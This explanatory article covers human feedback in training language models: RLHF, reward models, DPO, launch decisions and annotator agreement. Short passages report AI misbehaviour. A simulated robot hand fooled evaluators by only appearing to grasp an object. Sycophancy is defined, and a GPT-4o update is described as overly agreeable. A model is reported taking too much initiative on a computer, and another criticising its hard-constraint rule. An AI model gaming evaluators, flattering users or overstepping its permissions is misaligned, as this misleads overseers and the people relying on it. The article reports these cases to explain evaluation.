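# Human feedback as a source of judgement on AI outputs

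## What does it mean for people to judge an AI system's output?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of human writing until it can predict which words are likely to come next in a text. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction. The user types a request, called the prompt, and the model returns an output, which may be a sentence, a poem, a computer program or, in recent systems, a slide deck or a working spreadsheet.

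A model that predicts text well does not necessarily give good answers. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model with no further training tends to reproduce the patterns of its source material, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore show outputs to people and use their judgements to adjust the model. The most prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict people's ratings and the first learns to produce outputs that score well. The word "evaluator" covers the people who give this feedback, as well as investors who judge outputs when deciding which AI companies to fund and customers who judge them when they rate an answer or cancel a subscription.

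### Why many outputs have no automatic check

Some outputs can be checked without an evaluator, such as the name of France's capital or a program that either passes or fails its unit tests (short automatic checks that code does what it should). *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes these closed-ended tasks from open-ended ones, where several answers may be acceptable depending on the audience and purpose. Essays, summaries of long documents, legal reasoning and strategic advice are open-ended. A computer can count how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, but two summaries can share nearly all their words and still disagree on whether a drug is safe.

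Business documents belong largely to the open-ended group. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations built 1,320 tasks from their actual work, including spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. A task took an experienced professional seven hours on average. The OpenAI team found the results hard to grade by machine, so for 220 of the tasks it had experts from the relevant occupation compare deliverables without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

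Such experts lack ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual quality of an output, established independently of the judgement under test. Ground truth can be missing even when a real-world outcome seems to provide it. A court rules for one side, but *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strong legal brief may lose on bad facts and a weak one may win because the law plainly favours the client. One way of grading also cannot serve as the standard for another, since each has its own definition of quality.

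*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) treats ground truth as a matter of degree. Surface facts, such as how often a name occurs in a document, are at one end of the scale. If two people give different counts, at least one of them has made a mistake. The middle of the scale covers patterns that written guidelines can define fairly well but that still leave room for reasonable dispute, such as what an ambiguous photograph shows. The far end covers judgements that require people to draw on their own background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement over these judgements carries information about the people, which researchers lose if they average the answers.

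Forcing people to agree can also distort their judgements. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

### The forms a judgement takes

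An evaluator can give an output a rating, such as 1 to 5. Ratings show degrees, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. A binary judgement (acceptable or not) avoids that problem but doesn't show degrees. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a binary judgement that the user volunteers, usually with no stated criterion. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, such as two points if the memo cites the right clause and one point off for an invented fact. A purchase or renewal is also a judgement of sorts, although it reflects price, habit and the available alternatives as well as output quality.

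The form of judgement affects the result. Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers judge outputs for 30 legal tasks, some by rubric and some by pairwise comparison. Because there was no ground truth, the researchers instructed one model to write excellent, good and intermediate versions, then checked which method recovered that order. Comparisons did far better, with an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The gap was smaller for individual judgements. The lawyers favoured the better version 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% of the time by rubric, where chance would give 50%. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubrics.

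That result deserves less weight because the better versions were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which output was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the excellent versions. Length may be part of quality in legal work, or the lawyers may have used it as a shortcut for judging quality. A rubric also leaves a record of why an output scored as it did, which a bare preference does not.

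### Correct, useful, liked

Each of these forms can be used to judge at least three things: whether the output is correct, whether it is useful to the person who asked, and whether the evaluator likes it. An output can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a tax memo may be correct but useless to a client who needed a yes or no, or charming but wrong. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, user satisfaction can be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness but not of factual accuracy.

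Evaluators who are asked to pick "the better one" decide for themselves how much each quality counts. The experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study weighed structure, style and format as well as correctness. Of the models they compared in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. The study's main measure, the share of comparisons in which a model beat or matched the human professional, combines these strengths in one number, although someone choosing a model to prepare accounts would want to see them separately.

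### Who judges, and with how much time

Conditions vary enormously even among paid evaluators. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that contractors who rated answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes for each. Company staff judge too. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's account of its informal "vibe checks", in which people try a model before launch to catch problems that automatic tests might miss. OpenAI then gives a promising version to a small number of users and, as OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains, looks at their thumbs up and down, their choices between two answers and their patterns of use. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.)

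Investors judge a whole company, and its outputs are only one part of that. In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) found that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for a share of them, rate the management team as more important than the product or technology. The survey reached 885 venture capitalists between November 2015 and March 2016, according to NBER's summary of the same title, so it predates today's language models. It also covers start-ups of every kind. Respondents reported an average of 118 hours of research per investment, but that time covers the whole business.

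| Setting | Who judges | What they see | Time | Decision that follows | Does the judgement return to training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development: paid review | Contractors and hired experts | A prompt and one or more outputs, often with the source hidden | From three minutes for some Bard answers to over an hour in GDPval | Which output, or which version of a model, counts as better | Often. Some judgements train the model, others only measure it |
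| Development: before launch | Company staff | A new version they can try freely | Varies with the release | Launch, repair or hold back | Not directly |
| Investment | Venture capitalists and other funders | A demonstration, the founders, company figures | About 118 hours per investment on average, for the whole company | Whether to fund, and on what terms | No, though the money pays for further development |
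| Marketplace | Users and buyers | Outputs for their own requests and, later, the consequences | Seconds for a thumbs-up, months for a renewal | Keep using, switch or cancel | Sometimes. OpenAI used thumbs data as a training signal in an April 2025 update |

### An invented example: the spreadsheet

Suppose a start-up sells an assistant that builds business spreadsheets, and a company that makes software for veterinary clinics asks it how large the market is. On a back sheet, the assistant lists 3,000 small clinics that spend £2,000 a year each, 1,200 larger ones that spend £5,000, and 800 chain branches that spend £10,000. These groups spend £6 million, £6 million and £8 million, or £20 million in total. But a hidden row contains a £12 million subtotal for the small and larger clinics, and the grand total includes this row, so it counts those clinics twice. The front page shows a market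 of £32 million above an attractive chart.

A paid reviewer has ten minutes to compare this workbook with another that has the right total and no chart. She reads both front pages, follows two links to sources, finds them sound, and picks the workbook with the chart. If her answer goes into training, the next version of the assistant becomes slightly more likely to draw charts but gets no signal about the formula.

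An investor sees the same workbook at a demonstration, where it appears within a minute of the request. He doesn't know how many veterinary clinics there are and has no reason to open the back sheet. He correctly concludes that the product is fast and its work looks professional.

The customer likes the workbook and clicks thumbs-up the same afternoon. She plans to win a tenth of the market, which at £32 million a year means £800,000 a quarter, and she hires for that. She makes £500,000 in sales that quarter, which is a tenth of the real market for that period. She has better evidence than anyone else that the workbook was wrong, but it is still ambiguous. She may find the hidden row, or she may blame her prices, her sales staff or the season and renew her subscription, in which case the start-up will have her on record as a satisfied customer.

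None of them was careless, and the workbook contains several different things to judge. Whether the total equals the sum of its parts is a surface fact on Kraus and Kroll's scale, and anyone can establish the ground truth by opening the right cell. People in the trade could dispute whether £10,000 is a sensible estimate for a chain branch, and judging the chart is a matter of taste.

### What an evaluator's answer is for

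Suppose the start-up now shows the workbook to ten reviewers and they disagree. Its next step should depend on why it asked them. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three accounts of what training gains from annotators, the paid evaluators who label or compare outputs.

On the *extension* account, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. The annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them at will. OpenAI's researchers described training InstructGPT, the company's 2022 model, this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They compared the labels of applicants for annotation work with their own and tended to reject those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

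On the *evidence* account, annotators know something that the designers do not, so the designers have reason to change their minds when the annotators disagree. The evidence may concern a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or the views of a community, such as what most people find offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant in this category. Its researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret those two words for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement.

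On the *authority* account, annotators' answers count because annotators have the standing to decide, much as a legislature's vote binds even people who think it mistaken. Coyne argues that a lone contractor lacks this standing, but that a group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its answers. His example is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which a system's builder states openly which groups, and in what proportions, should determine whether the system judges a comment toxic. One may object that annotators cannot have authority over the designers they work for. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then accept their rulings. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but a given developer has made one only if it would accept an answer it dislikes.

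The right annotators and questions differ between the accounts. Under the extension account, a developer picks annotators who think as it does and asks, "Which best fits company policy?" If the annotators' judgements are evidence about a fact, the developer needs experts and a question such as "Given what you know, is this true?" If they are evidence about a community, it needs a representative sample, or people with a good sense of what others think. Under the authority account, it needs to draw annotators fairly and ask a question that makes the stakes plain, such as "Should the system be able to produce this at all?"

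They also settle disagreement differently. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a reply offensive. Under extension, the designers can judge the reply themselves, and their view would prevail even if all ten annotators disagreed. Under evidence of community opinion, the developer wants to know that the split was 70%, and recording the reply only as "offensive" loses that information. Under authority, the majority might decide, although fairness could require giving extra weight to a minority that would otherwise lose every time.

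For questions of fact, the usual defence of majority rule is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and *p* is above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and more so as the group grows. For three people, the chance of a correct majority is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.6, this is 0.648, and with eleven people it rises to about 0.753. If *p* is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and less so as the group grows. If a reviewer with ten minutes has a 30% chance of noticing the hidden row in the spreadsheet, a majority of three notices it only 21.6% of the time, so the start-up would do better to act on the one reviewer who found it.

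Developers often don't say what annotators' judgements are supposed to represent. InstructGPT's annotators were told to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whose standard of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it experimentally. He also worries about who is responsible for the judgements. If a company selects annotators for their agreement with its staff and then presents the result as the public's choice, the public appears to have made a decision that the company made itself.

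Coyne proposes splitting the work by the quality being judged. Expert evidence would settle the dose of a medicine, and evidence of community opinion would settle what counts as offensive. The designers could choose the assistant's tone, since it is their product. For politically contested questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, he favours a body with authority. For the spreadsheet, accountants would judge the formulas and someone else would judge the charts. This costs more than asking one pool of people a general question, and Coyne concedes that it leaves open how much each quality should count when they conflict. A single general question leaves that choice to the reviewer. The reviewer who preferred the workbook with the chart had to decide without guidance how much the chart should count.

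## How is human review used while a model is being built?

The reviewer who picked the workbook with the chart gave the start-up one recorded choice. A large developer collects tens of thousands of such choices and turns them into a training signal. It also relies on people for several other jobs before and after that step.

The process begins with a model that has only learned to predict text. People write good answers to sample prompts, called demonstrations, and the developer trains the model to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. People then compare outputs from the fine-tuned model, and their choices guide a further round of training. Some evaluators also fill in a form about each output. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, annotators gave a quality score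 from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults, such as an invented fact or harmful advice. For specialised work, experts may write a rubric so that other people, or a model, can score outputs against the same criteria.

People also look for harmful behaviour, often by writing prompts meant to provoke it, which is called red teaming. Harm is hard to judge from the output alone. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because the answers relied too much on guesses about how someone would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Towards the end of development, staff try out release candidates, which are versions the company might launch, and advise on whether to launch them.

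### Turning choices into scores

A comparison produces a winner, but the usual training algorithms need a number for each output. Developers usually get one from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score *r* and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

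The logistic function σ turns any difference *d* into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The formula also works in reverse. If a share *p* of evaluators prefer A, the gap between the scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. When 73% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

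| Share who prefer A | Gap between the scores of A and B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 73% | 0.99 |
| 88% | 1.99 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

The formula assumes that one score per output can explain everybody's choices. If 73% of evaluators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the formula predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. But evaluators might prefer A to B for its chart, B to C for its sources, and C to A because it is shorter, and no set of three scores can produce all three preferences. The formula also gives the same gap of 1 whether every evaluator leans slightly towards A or 73% are certain of A and the other 27% are just as certain of B.

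Scores for outputs that people have already compared would be of little use in training, because the model keeps producing new ones. The developer therefore trains a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output that nobody has judged. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number instead of more text. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

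loss = −ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner much higher than the loser, and large when it scores the loser higher. Suppose 100 reviewers compare the two workbooks and 73 prefer the one with the chart. If the reward model scores both the same, the average loss is 0.693. If it scores the charted workbook 1 point higher, the loss falls to 0.583. But a gap of 3 points raises the loss to 0.859, because such a confident prediction produces a large loss for each of the 27 reviewers who disagreed.

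Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and a surprising result changes them more. When the gap is about 1, a win for the charted workbook widens it with a strength of 0.27, and a win for the plain one narrows it with a strength of 0.73. The charted workbook's 73 wins and the plain one's 27 therefore cancel out, and the gap settles at about 1. The hidden row in the spreadsheet affects the scores only if some reviewers noticed it and chose accordingly.

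### Training against the scores

The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes outputs for prompts, the reward model gives each output a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Early language experiments usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each update. Nobody has to read the outputs at this stage, so the developer can use far more of them than people could judge.

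If the score were the only goal, training could push the model towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an output, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average of ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) over the outputs that π produces, where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that π gives output *y* for prompt *x*. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

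*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from giving the same kind of answer every time, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy. This limits overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while actual quality falls.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

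π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

The ideal model π\* multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant starts equally likely to produce the charted workbook and the plain one, and the charted one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the ideal model produces the charted workbook 73% of the time, which is also the share of reviewers who preferred it. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is more than 99.99%. More than a quarter of the reviewers preferred the plain workbook, but with a penalty as weak as β = 0.1, customers would almost never see it. Real training only approximates the ideal model, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

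### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use the same equation to do without a separate reward model. Solved for the reward, it becomes:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π\*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so *Z*(*x*) cancels out. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the loss:

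loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(winner | *x*) / π₀(winner | *x*)) − β ln(π(loser | *x*) / π₀(loser | *x*)))

Minimising this loss makes winners more likely relative to losers than they were in the starting model. For example, if β is 0.5 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the formula implies that two thirds of evaluators prefer the winner. If more than two thirds prefer it in the comparisons, training widens the difference further.

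The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at summarising and at answering single requests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. But DPO still needs comparisons, and a reviewer's preference for the wrong workbook does as much harm in a DPO dataset as in one used for RLHF.

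### Robots and video games, 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early RLHF experiment, which did not involve text. The goal was to train programs on tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, a person can see whether a robot has cleaned a table, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards exactly that.

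The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the game scores and other built-in rewards from the program. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the program kept practising, with its rewards set by a reward model that the researchers updated as new answers came in.

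The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted to allow for a person answering at random 10% of the time. With this adjustment, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring of two clips never exceeded 95%, however large the gap between their scores. The plain formula has no such ceiling, so one careless answer about an obvious case can distort the scores.

With 700 human answers, the robotics programs came close to programs trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 answers. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the program trained on human feedback beat one trained on the actual score with a comparable method, because contractors gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car, while the score only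 rewarded success. The results with real people came from a single run of each task, so small differences mean little.

The method also taught behaviours that had no built-in reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour of work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, and that the result was less elegant.

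When the researchers in this work collected comparisons only at the start of training, some programs playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, so people needed to keep judging new behaviour as the program changed.

A simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators rewarded this. More judging would not necessarily have solved the problem, because the learning algorithm was working as intended but the evaluators had trouble judging depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

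The study also tested whether comparisons work better than scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The researchers also preferred comparisons because they found that people were more consistent when choosing between clips than when scoring them.

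### Summaries, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to short summaries of Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. An earlier project had produced summaries that its annotators liked but its researchers did not, so this time the team gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether their choices matched the researchers' own.

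Annotators compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. Researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then asked people to compare the trained models' summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts.

People preferred summaries from the smaller model, which was trained on people's judgements, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Training on people's judgements therefore improved quality, as rated by the annotators, more than a tenfold increase in size did. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, the preference for these models over the human summaries fell by about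 5 percentage points, but people still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its feedback had come only from Reddit posts.

The researchers tested what the reward model had learned from the comparisons. When they swapped the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable on length. Annotators had made small edits that improved summaries. When those edits also made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore be more biased than the people whose choices it learned from.

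The experiment does not show whether comparisons were the best use of the annotators' time. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team could not afford to gather an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries, which might have improved the imitation model. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to have the advantage mainly where good examples take great skill or time to produce, which a Reddit summary of a few dozen words does not.

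### InstructGPT, 2022

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost any request customers might make. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model through OpenAI's website.

The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. For each prompt in another set of about 33,000, they ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. But these pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers treated each one as a separate example, the reward model began to memorise the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000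 prompts with no human labels.

The contractors preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, so better prompting made up only part of the difference. The fairest test of what the comparisons added is against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.

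To check whether the model had learned only the tastes of 40 people, the researchers hired a second group of contractors who had contributed no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also trained reward models on the preferences of some of the original contractors and tested them on others. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. These results are good evidence that the preferences extended beyond the first group. They are much weaker evidence about the preferences of people in general, because the second group came through the same hiring firms and more than 96% of the data was in English.

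Preference and accuracy did not always improve together. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Most InstructGPT models also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though people preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger.

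Training on the feedback also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers greatly reduced this decline by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training, which did not make contractors like the outputs any less.

### AI feedback and automatic checks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and developers have found two substitutes. The first is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the outputs. People write a principle, such as "choose the answer that gives less help to somebody planning a crime", and a model applies it to thousands of pairs of outputs. The developer can then fit a reward model to these choices with the same loss as before, or use them for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues describe work of this kind on safety and harmlessness, where a written rubric was the only human guidance for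 the model's choices.

Training a model on written principles moves human judgement earlier. People decide what the principle should be and whether the model applies it properly, rather than which of two answers is less harmful. Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a constitution. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's published report on a model's training and tests) notes that this was the first Claude model to criticise the rule that it must obey certain hard constraints even if it considers them unethical. People then have to decide whether to change the principle or the model.

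AI feedback is most useful when people can state the criterion clearly and the judging model can apply it. But it doesn't provide the independent judgements that Condorcet's theorem requires. If one model makes all the comparisons and overlooks hidden rows in spreadsheets, it will tend to make the same mistake throughout the data, and collecting more of its judgements won't correct the mistake.

The second substitute is a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check instead of an opinion. The developer still uses reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model's score with, for example, 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. This suits mathematics problems with known answers and much of programming. It would also have caught the spreadsheet error, since a check that compares the sum of the clinics' spending with the total on the front page would give the workbook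 with the £32 million total a 0, no matter how attractive its chart was.

Such a check covers only what somebody thought to test. The assistant could invent the clinics and still pass, as long as the column adds up. The developer could add a check that every figure has a source, but someone would still have to judge whether the sources support the figures and whether £10,000 is a sensible estimate for a chain branch. People also have to choose the problems, write the tests and notice when a model passes them in an unintended way.

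How much human comparison these methods can replace depends on what customers ask for. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, classification and question answering, which are relatively easy to check automatically, made up only about 18% of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Those figures describe OpenAI's customers in the early 2020s, and coding has since become a much larger share of model use. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, improved most over its predecessor in agentic coding (programming in which the model carries out many steps by itself), computer use and long projects of knowledge work. Tests can check much of the code, but a long business report raises the same difficulties as the spreadsheet.

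Developers still use human comparisons to train models. In 2026 Coyne described RLHF as still the dominant way to align a model after its initial training, with DPO becoming more popular. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6 each have a section on crowd workers. This shows that people still contribute, but not what share of the training signal comes from them. The case for keeping human comparisons is clearest for work where no test captures quality and a written principle would leave most of the judgement to the model that applies it.

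### Deciding whether to launch

Once a release candidate exists, people decide whether the whole model is good enough, rather than supplying a signal for each output. In 2025, OpenAI used informal "vibe checks" to supplement prepared tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The company treated those tests as a proxy for usefulness to customers.

Testers' impressions only matter if they can change the decision to release a model. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that some experts had raised concerns about, and later said that behavioural problems such as invented facts or excessive agreeableness would be enough to block a launch. It also planned to let users volunteer to test a model before its general release.

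A company can also release a model despite known problems. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that some kinds of misbehaviour had increased, including a tendency to take too much initiative when operating a computer. The company concluded that none was serious enough to affect its assessment and released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of security and deployment safeguards. People have to decide how much overstepping is acceptable, even when tests can measure how often it happens.

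The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this process was breaking down. In his view, models were passing the formal tests so easily that the results were no longer very informative, and Anthropic had fallen back on general impressions. He thinks a developer should either accept what a passed test implies or admit that it needs a better test. He also objects that most of the evaluation in the card was Claude models judging Claude, so the people who approved the launch had less independent information than the number of tests would suggest.

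## How consistent are evaluators, and how many judgements does a comparison need?

Human evaluators are more independent of one another than repeated runs of one model, but they often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when comparing the same outputs. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not obviously make people more consistent.

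*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower figure, with Anthropic researchers and crowd workers agreeing about 63% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the workers agreed with each other. The team chose workers for how well they wrote and let them decide what counted as helpful, so it did little to match their judgements to its own.

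### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who guess between two outputs will agree half the time, so 63% is closer to guessing than it sounds. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by guessing. Correcting for chance matters most when studies offer different numbers of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which researchers and contractors picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time. Guessers would agree 25% of the time, so the kappa is nearly the same as Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's raw agreement was much higher, at 63%.

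| Judgements compared | Raw agreement | Agreement by guessing | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training contractors with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, second group with each other | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic 2022, researchers with crowd workers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| OpenAI 2019, researchers with contractors | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |

These kappas rest on the assumption that guessers choose every option equally often, which fails when one answer is much more common. If two people each call 90% of replies harmless, they will agree on 82% of replies even if they choose which ones at random (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 86% would then give a kappa of only 0.22.

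Smaller recent studies give similar results. For *SHARD* (2026), three crowd workers compared two replies to each of 50 prompts and either picked the more helpful one or called a tie. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48. All three gave different answers on only one prompt, while random answers would have done so on about eleven. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed how well assistants supported their users' agency. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was 0.32 on alpha, a statistic related to kappa that also works for numerical scores.

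### Error, ambiguity or different values

Some disagreement is error. In OpenAI's summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

Independent errors would produce almost exactly this pattern. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person, researchers included, picks it 83% of the time. Two people then agree about 72% of the time, either because both are right or because both are wrong (0.83² + 0.17²). A majority of three is right about 92% of the time and agrees with a researcher about 78% of the time. If this is what happened, the annotators were considerably more accurate than their agreement rate suggests.

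But the same numbers would appear if neither summary were objectively better and 83% of people sincerely preferred one while 17% preferred the other. One answer per person isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Vague questions also cause disagreement. During work on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, researchers and crowd workers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer was also harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers blamed their own criteria, which were too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed them. The workers had become better at applying the researchers' definition of harm. Under Coyne's extension account, that is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that the definition was right, and some of the original disagreement over gun control was probably about values.

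Agreement also depends on what is being judged. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed 86% of the time on harmlessness and 70% on helpfulness. In *HREF* (2024), which tests how well models follow instructions, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. A single agreement rate for a whole dataset can therefore hide low agreement on parts of it.

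### Answers with no preference behind them

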